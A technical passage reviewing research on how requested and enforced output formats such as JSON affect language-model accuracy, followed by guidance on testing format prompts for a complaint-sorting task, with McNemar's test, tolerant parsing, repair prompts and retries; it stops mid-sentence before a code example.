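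The order of the fields also mattered. In the Last Letter task, a model joins the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in ordinary text and 1.8% in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON. All of its JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning. Because a model writes one token at a time, the answer could not draw on the reasoning that came after it.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected to the study's prompts and its method of extracting answers. Kurt's employer, .txt, sells software for constrained decoding and so has an interest in the outcome, but several of the objections are easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Tam and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers and called it a perfect parser. On one set of recorded text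 outputs, it gave an accuracy of 57%, while a few hand-written text patterns gave 61%.

Kurt also argued that JSON mode is not the same as enforcing a schema. According to OpenAI's documentation, JSON mode ensures valid JSON, but only Structured Outputs ensures that the output matches the schema. Tam and colleagues did test Structured Outputs on GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell from 94.6% with ordinary text to 91.7% with Structured Outputs on GSM8K, but rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter.

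Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained decoding came out ahead on all of them.

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so four points is about six answers. The unconstrained prompt for Last Letter already asked for JSON, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the format, not of asking for it. The rerun shows that bad prompts can exaggerate the penalty, but not whether a good prompt that asks for JSON does worse than one that doesn't.

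A later test of Gemini, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found that enforcing a schema lowered the model's score on Shuffled Objects from 97.2% in ordinary text to 86.2%. The task involves tracking who holds what after a series of swaps.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and writing tasks, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the reasoning tasks, each format had a place for the reasoning before the answer.

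Each model answered the same questions under three conditions. It answered freely, it answered with a prompt that asked for the format, or it answered with such a prompt under constrained decoding. The first two conditions differ only in the prompt, and the last two only in the decoder. The total penalty therefore splits into two parts:

$$Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{enforced}} = (Q_{\text{free}} - Q_{\text{asked}}) + (Q_{\text{asked}} - Q_{\text{enforced}}).$$

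Six of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. These are their averages on the three reasoning tests, counting a correct answer as correct in any format:

| Condition | Compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | n/a | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered answer quality by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered quality by another 1.6, so nearly three quarters of the loss came from the prompt. Enforcement raised compliance by 36.5 points but didn't improve the answers. With enforcement, 8% of outputs were still invalid, perhaps because some reached the 8,192-token limit before they were complete.

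The decoder mattered more in some combinations. When SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did mathematics in JSON, enforcement increased its loss from 11.9 points to 22.8. The grammars may be part of the cause. The XML grammar for MATH-500 banned "<" and ">" inside the reasoning, so a model could not write an ordinary inequality. Enforcing XML increased the loss on mathematics by 4 to 8 points for five of the six models. Enforcing JSON also made most of them worse at mathematics, so the banned symbols can't be the whole explanation.

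Changing the wording of the request did not remove the penalty. When JSON was requested but not enforced, the average loss was 4.7 points if the prompt gave the schema, 4.9 if it gave two worked examples and 5.8 if it gave both. Worked examples often make a model follow the format, but here they did not reduce the loss in reasoning performance.

Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics answers with fixed extraction rules and found an average loss of 10.1 points. Because the rules often missed correct answers surrounded by markup, the researchers switched to a model judge. The measured loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent penalty had come from the scoring method.

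Structured answers were also shorter than free-form answers to the same question in 71% of about 110,000 comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when the length changed most in either direction. This is consistent with the idea that a format request cuts reasoning short, but a hard question could also cause both an unusual length and an unstable answer.

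In the writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered a model judge's ratings by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale for the five models with reported results. To check whether the markup itself lowered the ratings, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the text rated again. Most of the loss remained. For Qwen3 8B it shrank from 13.7 points to 10.1, so markup may have affected some of the ratings.

The effect of constrained decoding may also depend on the model's training. Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models often did worse with it on text-generation tasks.

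### Closed models

The other four models in the study by Lee and colleagues are closed (available only through the developer's service). Three of them lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The table shows the change in accuracy from free-form output, in points, averaged over the three reasoning tests.

| Model | Format requested | JSON enforced | Other formats enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
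| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | Not available |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 | Not available |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | +1.5 | −21.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −3.3 | −9.6 |

The gains came largely from the logic puzzles. On mathematics and science alone, GPT-5.4 nano lost 1.4 points on average when the prompt asked for a format.

GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well but not the other enforced formats. Its mathematics score fell from 88.9% in free form to 29.5% under enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's training in structured output covered JSON but not other grammars. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so a newer model can be much worse at a particular format.

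Four closed models are too few to show that closed models in general are immune. Three of the open models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none had more than 32 billion, so size or training could matter more than whether the weights are public.

### Answering first and formatting second

If the penalty comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them in separate steps should remove it. Tam and colleagues had already found that when models answered in ordinary text and then converted their answers to the required format, most scored almost the same as with ordinary text alone.

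Lee and colleagues tested two ways of separating reasoning from formatting in the open models. In the two-call method, the model answers freely, and a second call puts the answer into the required format. In the other, the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it writes its formatted answer. The table shows averages over the three reasoning tests and all four formats.

| Method | Change from free-form (points) |
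|---|---|
| One call, no thinking | −5.0 |
| Two calls, no thinking | +1.9 |
| One call with thinking | +0.8 |

The last row compares structured and free-form answers that both used thinking. Two calls significantly improved accuracy over one call without thinking in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and worsened it in 2. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

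The small gain from two calls is odd, because reformatting an answer can't make it more accurate. But the second call also included the question, so the model could complete or correct its draft, and some of the gain may come from this second attempt. A control that gave the model two free-form attempts would separate the two effects.

The second call can also spoil a good answer. When the prompt gave Qwen3 8B a LaTeX grammar but no examples, using two calls put its score on the logic puzzles 36.3 points below free-form, compared with 31.3 points below for one call. Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens.

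On writing tasks, two calls recovered much of the lost quality in most of the models, but thinking did not. Thinking may help a model solve a problem before formatting the solution, but the model still has to write a LaTeX essay inside the markup.

Other methods keep a single output but delay the constraint. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then constrained decoding begins. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes writing an unrestricted draft and then converting it under constraints. Both methods need control over the decoder, which using two separate calls does not.

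*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that training a model to reason can weaken its ability to follow instructions. Turning on thinking in an existing model is a different change, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance in the audio tests. The compliance figures from Lee and colleagues cover only runs without thinking, so anyone who uses thinking to protect accuracy would need to measure compliance again.

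### Heavy and light schemas

The schemas so far had only two fields. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used one with 25 named fields, some of which the model had to repeat for every known value or step. The fields included a restatement of the problem, its units, potential pitfalls, a check of each step and an alternative method.

A long prompt might lower accuracy even without JSON, so Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same content in prose under headings. The table shows accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, averaged over three runs where available.

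| Model | Plain reasoning | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | Not reported | 44.0% |

Haiku lost 8 points from the extra instructions and another 28 when it had to put the content into JSON. GPT-4o mini lost 9 and 19 points. XML lowered scores about as much as JSON did, so the problem was not specific to JSON.

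Separate runs used the same problems with lighter schemas. The light schema had a reasoning field and an answer field, much like the one Lee and colleagues used. The medium schema had fields for an approach, a list of steps and an answer.

| Output | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON, answer only | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
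| Light JSON | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Medium JSON | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Heavy JSON | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

The light schema barely lowered scores, even on these hard problems. The answer-only schema sharply lowered GPT-4o's score, probably because it left no room for reasoning. Haiku did surprisingly well with it. The scoring program took the last number in the output if it could not read the JSON, so Haiku may have ignored the instruction and reasoned outside the object. Fan does not report how often the outputs complied.

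Fan also instructed the models to solve the problem in ordinary language and then restate the solution in JSON within the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% with the heavy schema to 82.0%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%.

However, the delayed prompt also used a much smaller schema, similar to the medium one. Haiku scored 86.0% with the medium schema and no delay, so the smaller schema alone could explain its recovery. The evidence for delaying the format is stronger for GPT-4o mini, which scored only 47.1% with the medium schema.

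The most restrictive interface reduced accuracy the most. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, a structured request to a program, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model sent only the call's arguments and wrote no reasoning first.

### Spare capacity or too few tokens

Fan's explanation for these results is that a strong model has enough spare capacity to handle the format, while a model near its limits has to give up some of its reasoning. But Sonnet and Haiku scored nearly the same with plain reasoning, and only Haiku's score collapsed under the heavy schema, so accuracy without a format can't be enough to measure spare capacity.

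Fan points instead to efficiency. On the hard problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But in the main tests each output could have at most 2,048 tokens, so a wordy model was more likely to run out of room. Raising the limit recovered most of Haiku's loss:

| Haiku 4.5, output and token limit | Accuracy | Outputs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning, 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
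| Heavy JSON, 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| Heavy JSON, 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| Heavy JSON, 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

Heavy JSON with the highest limit did slightly better than detailed prose with the lowest. The 28-point gap between prose and JSON is therefore weak evidence that JSON harmed Haiku's reasoning.

Nearly all the outputs that Haiku finished were correct. At the lowest limit, 49 of the 100 outputs were incomplete, and 45 of those were wrong. Accuracy was about 53%, so roughly 49 of the 51 complete outputs must have been right. The problems it finished were probably easier, but these figures show little sign of damaged reasoning in the finished outputs.

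They also cast doubt on Fan's claim that Haiku erred mostly by leaving out reasoning steps because it stopped early to fill in fields. Almost all of Haiku's wrong answers came from outputs cut off at the token limit. Fan reports no parse failures only because the program fell back on the last number in the text. In an incomplete output, that number would usually come from an intermediate step.

The GPT-4o mini results better support the capacity account. None of the model's outputs reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Its losses also grew as the schema got heavier. Across models and tests, the format penalty was generally larger where performance without a format was weaker.

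Other results fit less well. GPT-4o started lower than GPT-4o mini on the hard problems but lost less than half as much under heavy JSON. On an object-tracking task, GPT-4o mini scored 90% without a required format but lost 24 points with one. Fan's practical rule is that a required format is safe when a model scores above 90% without it, and this case is right at that threshold.

The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, may also contradict the rule, which predicts no loss at its level of accuracy. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. That is a difference of seven problems, which could be due to chance. It also lost 4 points on GPQA. The two results together were statistically significant, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data.

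Sonnet's resistance is also uncertain. In a later repeat, it scored only 60% and 63% with the heavy schema, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but a developer using a heavy schema would see the same drop whatever the cause.

### Why two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Haiku 4.5 lost nothing on mathematics in one study and 36 points in the other. The two tests differed in several ways:

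| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Two fields | 25 named fields |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 of the hardest |
| Scoring | Model judge | Exact match on a number |
| Accuracy without a format | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Change when asked for JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

In Fan's other tests, Haiku lost no points on the same hard problems when the schema was light, so difficulty alone does not explain the conflict. With the heavy schema, raising the limit to 8,192 tokens reduced the loss from 36.2 points to 4.7, so most of the loss also depended on a low token limit. On the easier GSM8K problems, Haiku scored 96% both with the heavy schema and without JSON.

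The large loss therefore appeared only when hard problems were combined with a long schema and a low token limit. Hard problems needed long solutions, the schema made those solutions longer, and the limit cut them off. Different scoring methods may account for a few points of the loss, but nothing close to all 36.

The 4.7 points that remained with the higher limit may be due to the JSON format, the extra content the schema required, or chance. Running the detailed prose prompt with 8,192 tokens would help separate the first two.

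Both studies gave credit to correct answers in the wrong format, so neither result shows that a strict parser could have read the outputs. In the WISE tests, Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that never produced directly parseable JSON.

### Studies that found no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks with JSON, XML and YAML. The structured and unstructured prompts both asked for reasoning and an answer, and each task used several versions of the system prompt. They then used a statistical test to check whether the format, the system prompt, both or neither had changed the results.

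The count of 48 includes each of 24 combinations of task and format twice, once at a 5% threshold for statistical significance and once at 10%, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. At the 5% threshold, format had a statistically significant effect in 2 of the 24 combinations, when chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy on tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

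These results are good evidence that a simple schema does not greatly reduce GPT-4o's accuracy in general. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect, since a test can miss a real difference. On one set of questions about operating computer systems, accuracy was 25% without JSON and 33% with it, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

These results agree with Fan's, where GPT-4o's score did not drop with the light schema and all four main models scored about the same on easy problems with any format. Together they suggest that a schema with separate fields for reasoning and the answer is usually safe for a model as strong as GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues also found that o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

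### When structure helps

Some formats improve answers by making the model reason first. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 guessed the answers to 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning when it answered in free form. A required reasoning field prevented this and raised its score. Nemotron 3 Nano often started its free-form answers with a table and filled it in before working through the clues, but it worked through them first when it had to answer in JSON.

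Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano also did better on the logic puzzles with structure. In a manual check of 100 cases for each model, most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors, so the gains did not come only from easier scoring. The models improved because their free-form approaches to one kind of puzzle were poor, and a good instruction to reason step by step might have helped as much.

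A required format can improve accuracy on classification tasks. Tam and colleagues asked models to choose a patient's disease from a list of 49. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in ordinary text, 60.3% when asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers. Answers may also have been harder to extract from ordinary text, in which case part of the gain came from easier parsing rather than better diagnoses.

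Sorting financial texts into five categories was their closest test to the complaint task. Compared with ordinary text, JSON mode raised accuracy by about 3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash and lowered it by about 5 for Llama 3 8B. These changes are much smaller than those in the reasoning tests, as one would expect for a task that needs few intermediate steps.

The same format can help in one subject and hurt in another. With a heavy schema that made it analyse every option, Haiku 4.5 gained 15 points on law questions but lost 13 on physics. Fan suggests that comparing options suits law, while physics needs a continuous derivation. That explanation is tentative because the test had only 100 questions per subject and one run.

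### Protecting the quality of the complaint outputs

The complaint format is light and choosing a category takes little reasoning, so the penalty is likely to be small. The evidence does not rule out a penalty for the company's own model. The newest model in these studies is Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2.

In the current format, the model writes the summary before the category, so it can use the facts in the summary when it chooses the category. If the company changes to JSON, `summary` should still come before `category`, and the program should check that the model keeps that order.

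The token limit should leave plenty of room for the longest compliant output and any reasoning that counts towards the limit. Before blaming the format for wrong or missing categories, the company should count how many outputs the limit cut off.

If a free-form prompt gives clearly better categories, the company could try two calls. The first would ask for a two-sentence summary and a category in any layout. The second would receive that draft with this instruction:

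```text
Put the draft below into the required format. Copy its summary and
category without changing them. Write the summary, then ###, then
the category.
```

The first call should ask for two sentences, because the second call might leave out the refund request if it had to shorten a longer summary. The company can also compare the category in the draft with the one in the final output. If they differ, the second call changed the answer as well as its format.

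## Testing a format prompt and handling the outputs that fail

The company now has a revised zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with four examples, and it can find out which works better only by testing both on its own complaints. Some outputs will break the format with either prompt, so it also needs a procedure for handling them.

### Setting up the comparison

The company picks 200 past complaints at random, and its staff record the correct category for each. None of the 200 should appear among the examples in the few-shot prompt, because the model could then copy the answer. Both prompts should use the same model, settings and instruction, so that the examples are the only difference. The company should send both prompts for each complaint at about the same time, so that any change in the provider's service during the test reaches both at about the same point.

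The checker has to be final before anyone sees the results, because people may otherwise be tempted to relax a rule that a favourite prompt keeps breaking. If a real fault turns up later, the company can correct it and rescore both prompts, provided it saved every raw output. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, for example, the researchers revised their parsing rule without looking at any of the probabilities in the responses, so they could not choose the rule that gave the result they wanted.

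Small changes in wording can greatly change compliance, as the WISE results showed, so the company should write the instruction in three ways and run each with and without the examples. If the examples help under all three wordings, the result probably doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

A person then reads the category in every output, including the non-compliant ones, without knowing which prompt produced the output. Removing separators and code fences beforehand makes the prompt harder to guess.

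### Testing the difference in compliance

Suppose that one wording gives these results. All the complaint figures in this section are illustrative.

| | Few-shot complies | Few-shot fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot complies | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Zero-shot fails | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The examples fixed 26 outputs and broke 8. McNemar's test again uses only the complaints where the results differ, here 34. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 34 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. With $b$ fixes and $c$ breaks, the test statistic is

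$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{17^2}{34} = 8.5.$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.004, so equally good prompts would produce a split this uneven only about four times in a thousand.

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with the smooth chi-squared distribution. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in model responses, uses the same formula. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) omits the correction. Omitting it here would give 9.5. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) applies the correction when at least 25 results differ, and otherwise calculates the exact probability from the binomial distribution, as for a series of coin tosses.

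Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If the test treated the outputs as coming from 400 unrelated complaints, the p-value would be about 0.01.

The p-value doesn't give the size of the gain. With $n$ complaints, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in compliance is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which gives 9 points, plus or minus 5.6. The company can conclude that the examples raised compliance for this model on complaints like these, by somewhere between 3 and 15 points. It can't assume the same for another model. It should also read the 8 broken outputs, because the examples may have introduced a new kind of failure, such as copied text.

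### Why a non-significant result does not show equal quality

Suppose the number of complaints categorized correctly, ignoring format, falls from 150 with the zero-shot prompt to 146 with the few-shot prompt. The few-shot prompt corrects 8 of the zero-shot prompt's errors but makes 12 new ones. The statistic is $(4-1)^2/20 = 0.45$, with a p-value of about 0.5. The exact version of the test, which suits a count as small as 20, gives the same p-value.

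The company can't tell whether the examples made the categories worse, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 2.4. With 20 differing results, the exact test would be significant at the 5% level only if the split were at least 15 to 5, which is a loss of 5 points. A real loss of 3 or 4 points would therefore usually go undetected.

Published comparisons have the same problem. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini and found no significant difference on any of its German tests. In one of them, the confidence interval extended about 25 points in each direction.

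To show that the examples do no serious harm, the company must decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, say 3 points. The whole confidence interval for the difference must then lie above −3. If the two prompts' results keep differing on about a tenth of complaints, the test would need about 430 complaints even if the prompts did equally well overall.

Compliance and correctness also have to come together in the same output before the software can use it. These figures are consistent with the totals above:

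| | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 160 | 178 |
| Correct, in any format | 150 | 146 |
| Compliant and correct | 128 | 137 |
| Accuracy of compliant outputs | 80% | 77% |

The few-shot prompt gives nine more usable outputs, although it gets slightly fewer categories right overall. Its compliant outputs are three percentage points less accurate, but that comparison has the same weakness as EstTrueE, because the two percentages are calculated from different complaints. If the software discards failures, the third row matters most, and the company should run McNemar's test on that row too.

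### Several wordings and repeated runs

Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* uses, corrects for this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If three few-shot versions gave p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20 against the zero-shot prompt, the corrected values would be 0.012, 0.06 and 0.20, and only the first would still be below 0.05.

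Another approach is to choose one main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026) compared four prompts on the same 902 items to see how often models adopted false answers. It named one comparison as the primary test and described the others as exploratory, without correcting them for multiple comparisons. The company could do the same by using one set of complaints to pick a wording, then testing only that wording on a fresh set.

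Because outputs vary from run to run, the company may also want to run each prompt several times. Three runs on 200 complaints give 600 outputs, but these are not independent, since a complaint that fails once is likely to fail again. A bootstrap over complaints accounts for this. The program draws 200 complaints at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs for each one it draws. It calculates the difference between the prompts and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences form the 95% confidence interval. *FutureBench* drew 5,000 such samples from its items.

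### A published case where examples lowered compliance

In *Split and Rephrase with Large Language Models*, Ponce, Etchegoyhen and colleagues (2024) reported compliance and quality separately and found that they moved in opposite directions. The task was to split a long sentence into shorter ones without changing its meaning. An output complied if it had at least two sentences. A program checked this by counting full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so a single sentence containing "Mr." would pass.

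The test used Alpaca 7B, a small early model, with no examples and with five. BERTScore measures how close an output is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Test set | Examples | Compliance | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSE (student essays) | None | 83.9% | 75.5 |
| DeSSE | Five | 68.7% | 84.6 |
| BiSECT (mainly medical texts) | None | 88.6% | 69.3 |
| BiSECT | Five | 65.9% | 73.2 |

The falls in compliance are too large to be chance, although the totals don't show how many sentences changed in each direction. Of DeSSE's 504 test sentences, about 423 complied without examples and 346 with them. McNemar's statistic would be smallest if the examples had fixed every original failure, and even then it would be about 24 for DeSSE and about 65 for BiSECT.

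The rise in BERTScore doesn't necessarily mean the examples improved the splitting. The reference answers reuse most of the source sentence, so an output that copies the sentence without splitting it may still score well. Separate BERTScores for split and unsplit outputs would help settle this.

Every example output contained at least two sentences, because Ponce and colleagues had removed pairs whose outputs did not. Compliant examples can therefore still lower compliance. Compliance was even lower when the examples matched the input poorly. With examples from BiSECT, whose sentences are much longer than DeSSE's, compliance on DeSSE was only 31.9% with five examples and 21.6% with ten.

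In February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo complied at least 99% of the time on both sets without examples in the prompt. Two other wordings of the request for a split kept its compliance just as high but lowered its BERTScore on DeSSE from 84.6 to about 80. A test of several wordings should therefore compare the content of the outputs as well as their format.

### Tolerant parsing

Once the company has chosen a prompt, it can handle the remaining failures in a fixed order, starting with the step that takes the least work and is least likely to change the content. It should first set aside refusals and outputs that reached the token limit. Reformatting won't complete an unfinished answer, so the company has to raise the limit.

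A tolerant parser costs nothing extra to run. This one uses the list of labels from the earlier parser. It accepts two to four hash marks, with or without backslashes, and ignores bold marks or a full stop around the category:

```python
import re

END = re.compile(r"(.+?)\s*(?:\\?#){2,4}[\s*]*(\w+)[\s*.]*", re.S)

def tolerant(output):
    match = END.fullmatch(output.strip())
    if not match or match[1].startswith("#"):
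        return None
    summary, label = match[1], match[2].capitalize()
    return (summary, label) if label in LABELS else None
```

The category must be the last word, so an order number such as "###4471" in the summary no longer causes a wrong split. The function rejects an output that begins with a heading and doesn't look for a category when the separator is missing, because parsing either output would require guesswork. The program still has to count the sentences in the summary.

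The company should keep using the strict checker to measure compliance. If it reports only what the tolerant parser recovers, it may not notice when a new model starts to break the format more often.

### Repair prompts

A repair prompt shows the model its own output, names the error and asks for a correction. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses one for multiple-choice questions in broken JSON. It requires the model to keep every question, option and answer unchanged, character for character, except where valid JSON needs a change such as an escaped quotation mark. It also forbids improvements to grammar, clarity or correctness. A version for the complaint task might be:

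```text
This output has no ### before the category. Add it. Do not change,
add or remove any words.

The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants the second payment
back. The kettle arrived on time and works well. Billing
```

A program can check that a repair changed only the format by removing all punctuation and symbols from the original and repaired outputs and comparing the words. This works when the repair fixes separators, but not when it fixes length, because turning three sentences into two usually requires new wording. Someone should check a sample of the length repairs for missing facts.

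Repairs can also change which prompt is better. In the illustrative test, the examples prevented a net 18 failures, but they add about 150 words to each of the 200 requests, or 30,000 words. Repairing those 18 outputs with prompts of about 150 words each would take under 3,000 words. If most repairs work, the zero-shot prompt may be cheaper, though the repaired summaries will arrive later.

*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) combines the first two steps. Its software corrects minor violations and sends major ones, such as incomplete JSON, back to the model for one retry. The retries raised compliance but took more time and tokens. They gave the most improvement per extra token when the prompt offered little context, as in zero-shot use.

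### Retries and failures that persist

A retry sends the original prompt again in the hope of a different output. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues measured how much repair and retries achieve together in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a study of which words models associate with each other. In one task, a model had to choose from 16 candidates the two words most closely related to a given word. The prompt included one worked example and required the format "output: word1, word2". Each of the eight models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, did this about 1.6 million times.

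A program checked that each output named exactly two words from the list and did not repeat the original word. If an output failed, the model received a repair prompt that restated the rules and said its answer was invalid. If the new answer also failed, the model got up to five more attempts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The last column shows the share of first-attempt failures that these steps fixed.

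| Model | First attempt | After repair and retries | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| rnj-1 | 62.3% | 99.0% | 97% |
| Mistral Nemo | 92.9% | 98.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 96.3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.5% | 97.1% | 69% |
| Falcon3 10B | 89.1% | 96.3% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.1% | 96.3% | 63% |
| Phi-4 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 86.8% | 27% |

Seven of the eight models ended between 96.3% and 99.0%. Mistral 7B started well ahead of rnj-1 but finished 12 points behind it, so the first-attempt rate is a poor predictor of how well repairs will work.

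If every attempt had the same independent 18.2% chance of failure, only about 7 in a million of Mistral 7B's trials would have failed all seven times. The actual figure was 132,000 in a million. The failures were not independent, because some inputs are much harder for a model than others. Write $q_i$ for the chance that an attempt on input $i$ fails. After $k$ attempts, the expected share of inputs that still fail is

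$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{\,k} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{k},$$

and the two sides are equal only if all inputs are equally hard or there is just one attempt. For instance, suppose a tenth of complaints always fail and the rest fail a tenth of the time. The first attempt fails on 19% of complaints. One retry leaves 10.9%, not the 3.6% that independence would predict, and no number of retries gets below 10%.

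The settings can also cause repeated failures. Schiekiera and colleagues allowed only 10 new tokens per output, so a model that repeated the word "output:" and chose long words could run out of tokens on every attempt. They don't report whether this happened to Mistral 7B.

The company should therefore limit retries to one or two and record the result of each. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, allows up to three retries. It logs an error category for each failed attempt and counts connection faults separately. If the same complaint fails twice with the same error, a different step is more likely to help than a third attempt.

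### How retries and exclusions bias the content

Retrying until an output complies can change which answers the company ends up with. Suppose that a model is torn over a type of complaint and chooses Billing half the time and Delivery half the time. When it chooses Billing it often adds an explanation, so 60% of those outputs comply, compared with 90% of the Delivery outputs. Among outputs that comply, the share that say Billing is

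$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 40\%.$$

Repeated retries would lower the share of complaints the model labels Billing from 50% to 40%, even though the complaints are the same. Discarding the failed outputs has the same effect on the totals. Repairing an output without changing its words avoids this shift because it keeps the label the model first gave.

Exclusions can also distort a comparison between prompts. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations, varied cues about the user's identity. Its software could not parse 209 of 6,840 responses. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the failure rate was 4.74% with no identity cue and 2.37% with one of the names used as a cue, and the differences between conditions were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Leaving out the failures could have created or hidden a difference in the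 recommendations. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison twice, first filling in the missing values to increase the difference as much as possible, then to reduce it as much as possible.

Failures were more common in *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages affect a model's yes-or-no judgements. About 7% of its 84,088 responses contained no readable answer, and the rate again differed between conditions. Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for about two thirds of these failures. Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers, the main effect kept its direction but its size became uncertain.

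*Hearsay or Fact?* sets a sensible rule in advance for failed responses. The software retries a failed response once and, if it fails again, records it as missing. The researchers then replace the missing values with those least favourable to their conclusion, and they treat the conclusion as robust to missing data only if it still holds.

### A second formatting call or an enforced format

If repair and a retry both fail, the company can use the second call described in the previous section and check the category in the same way. Using this call only after those failures avoids doubling the cost of processing every complaint.

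The last step is constrained decoding. The company doesn't necessarily have to change to JSON for this. According to OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a developer can require the text that a model passes to a custom tool to match a grammar or a regular expression, which is a pattern for text. This pattern describes the existing complaint format:

```text
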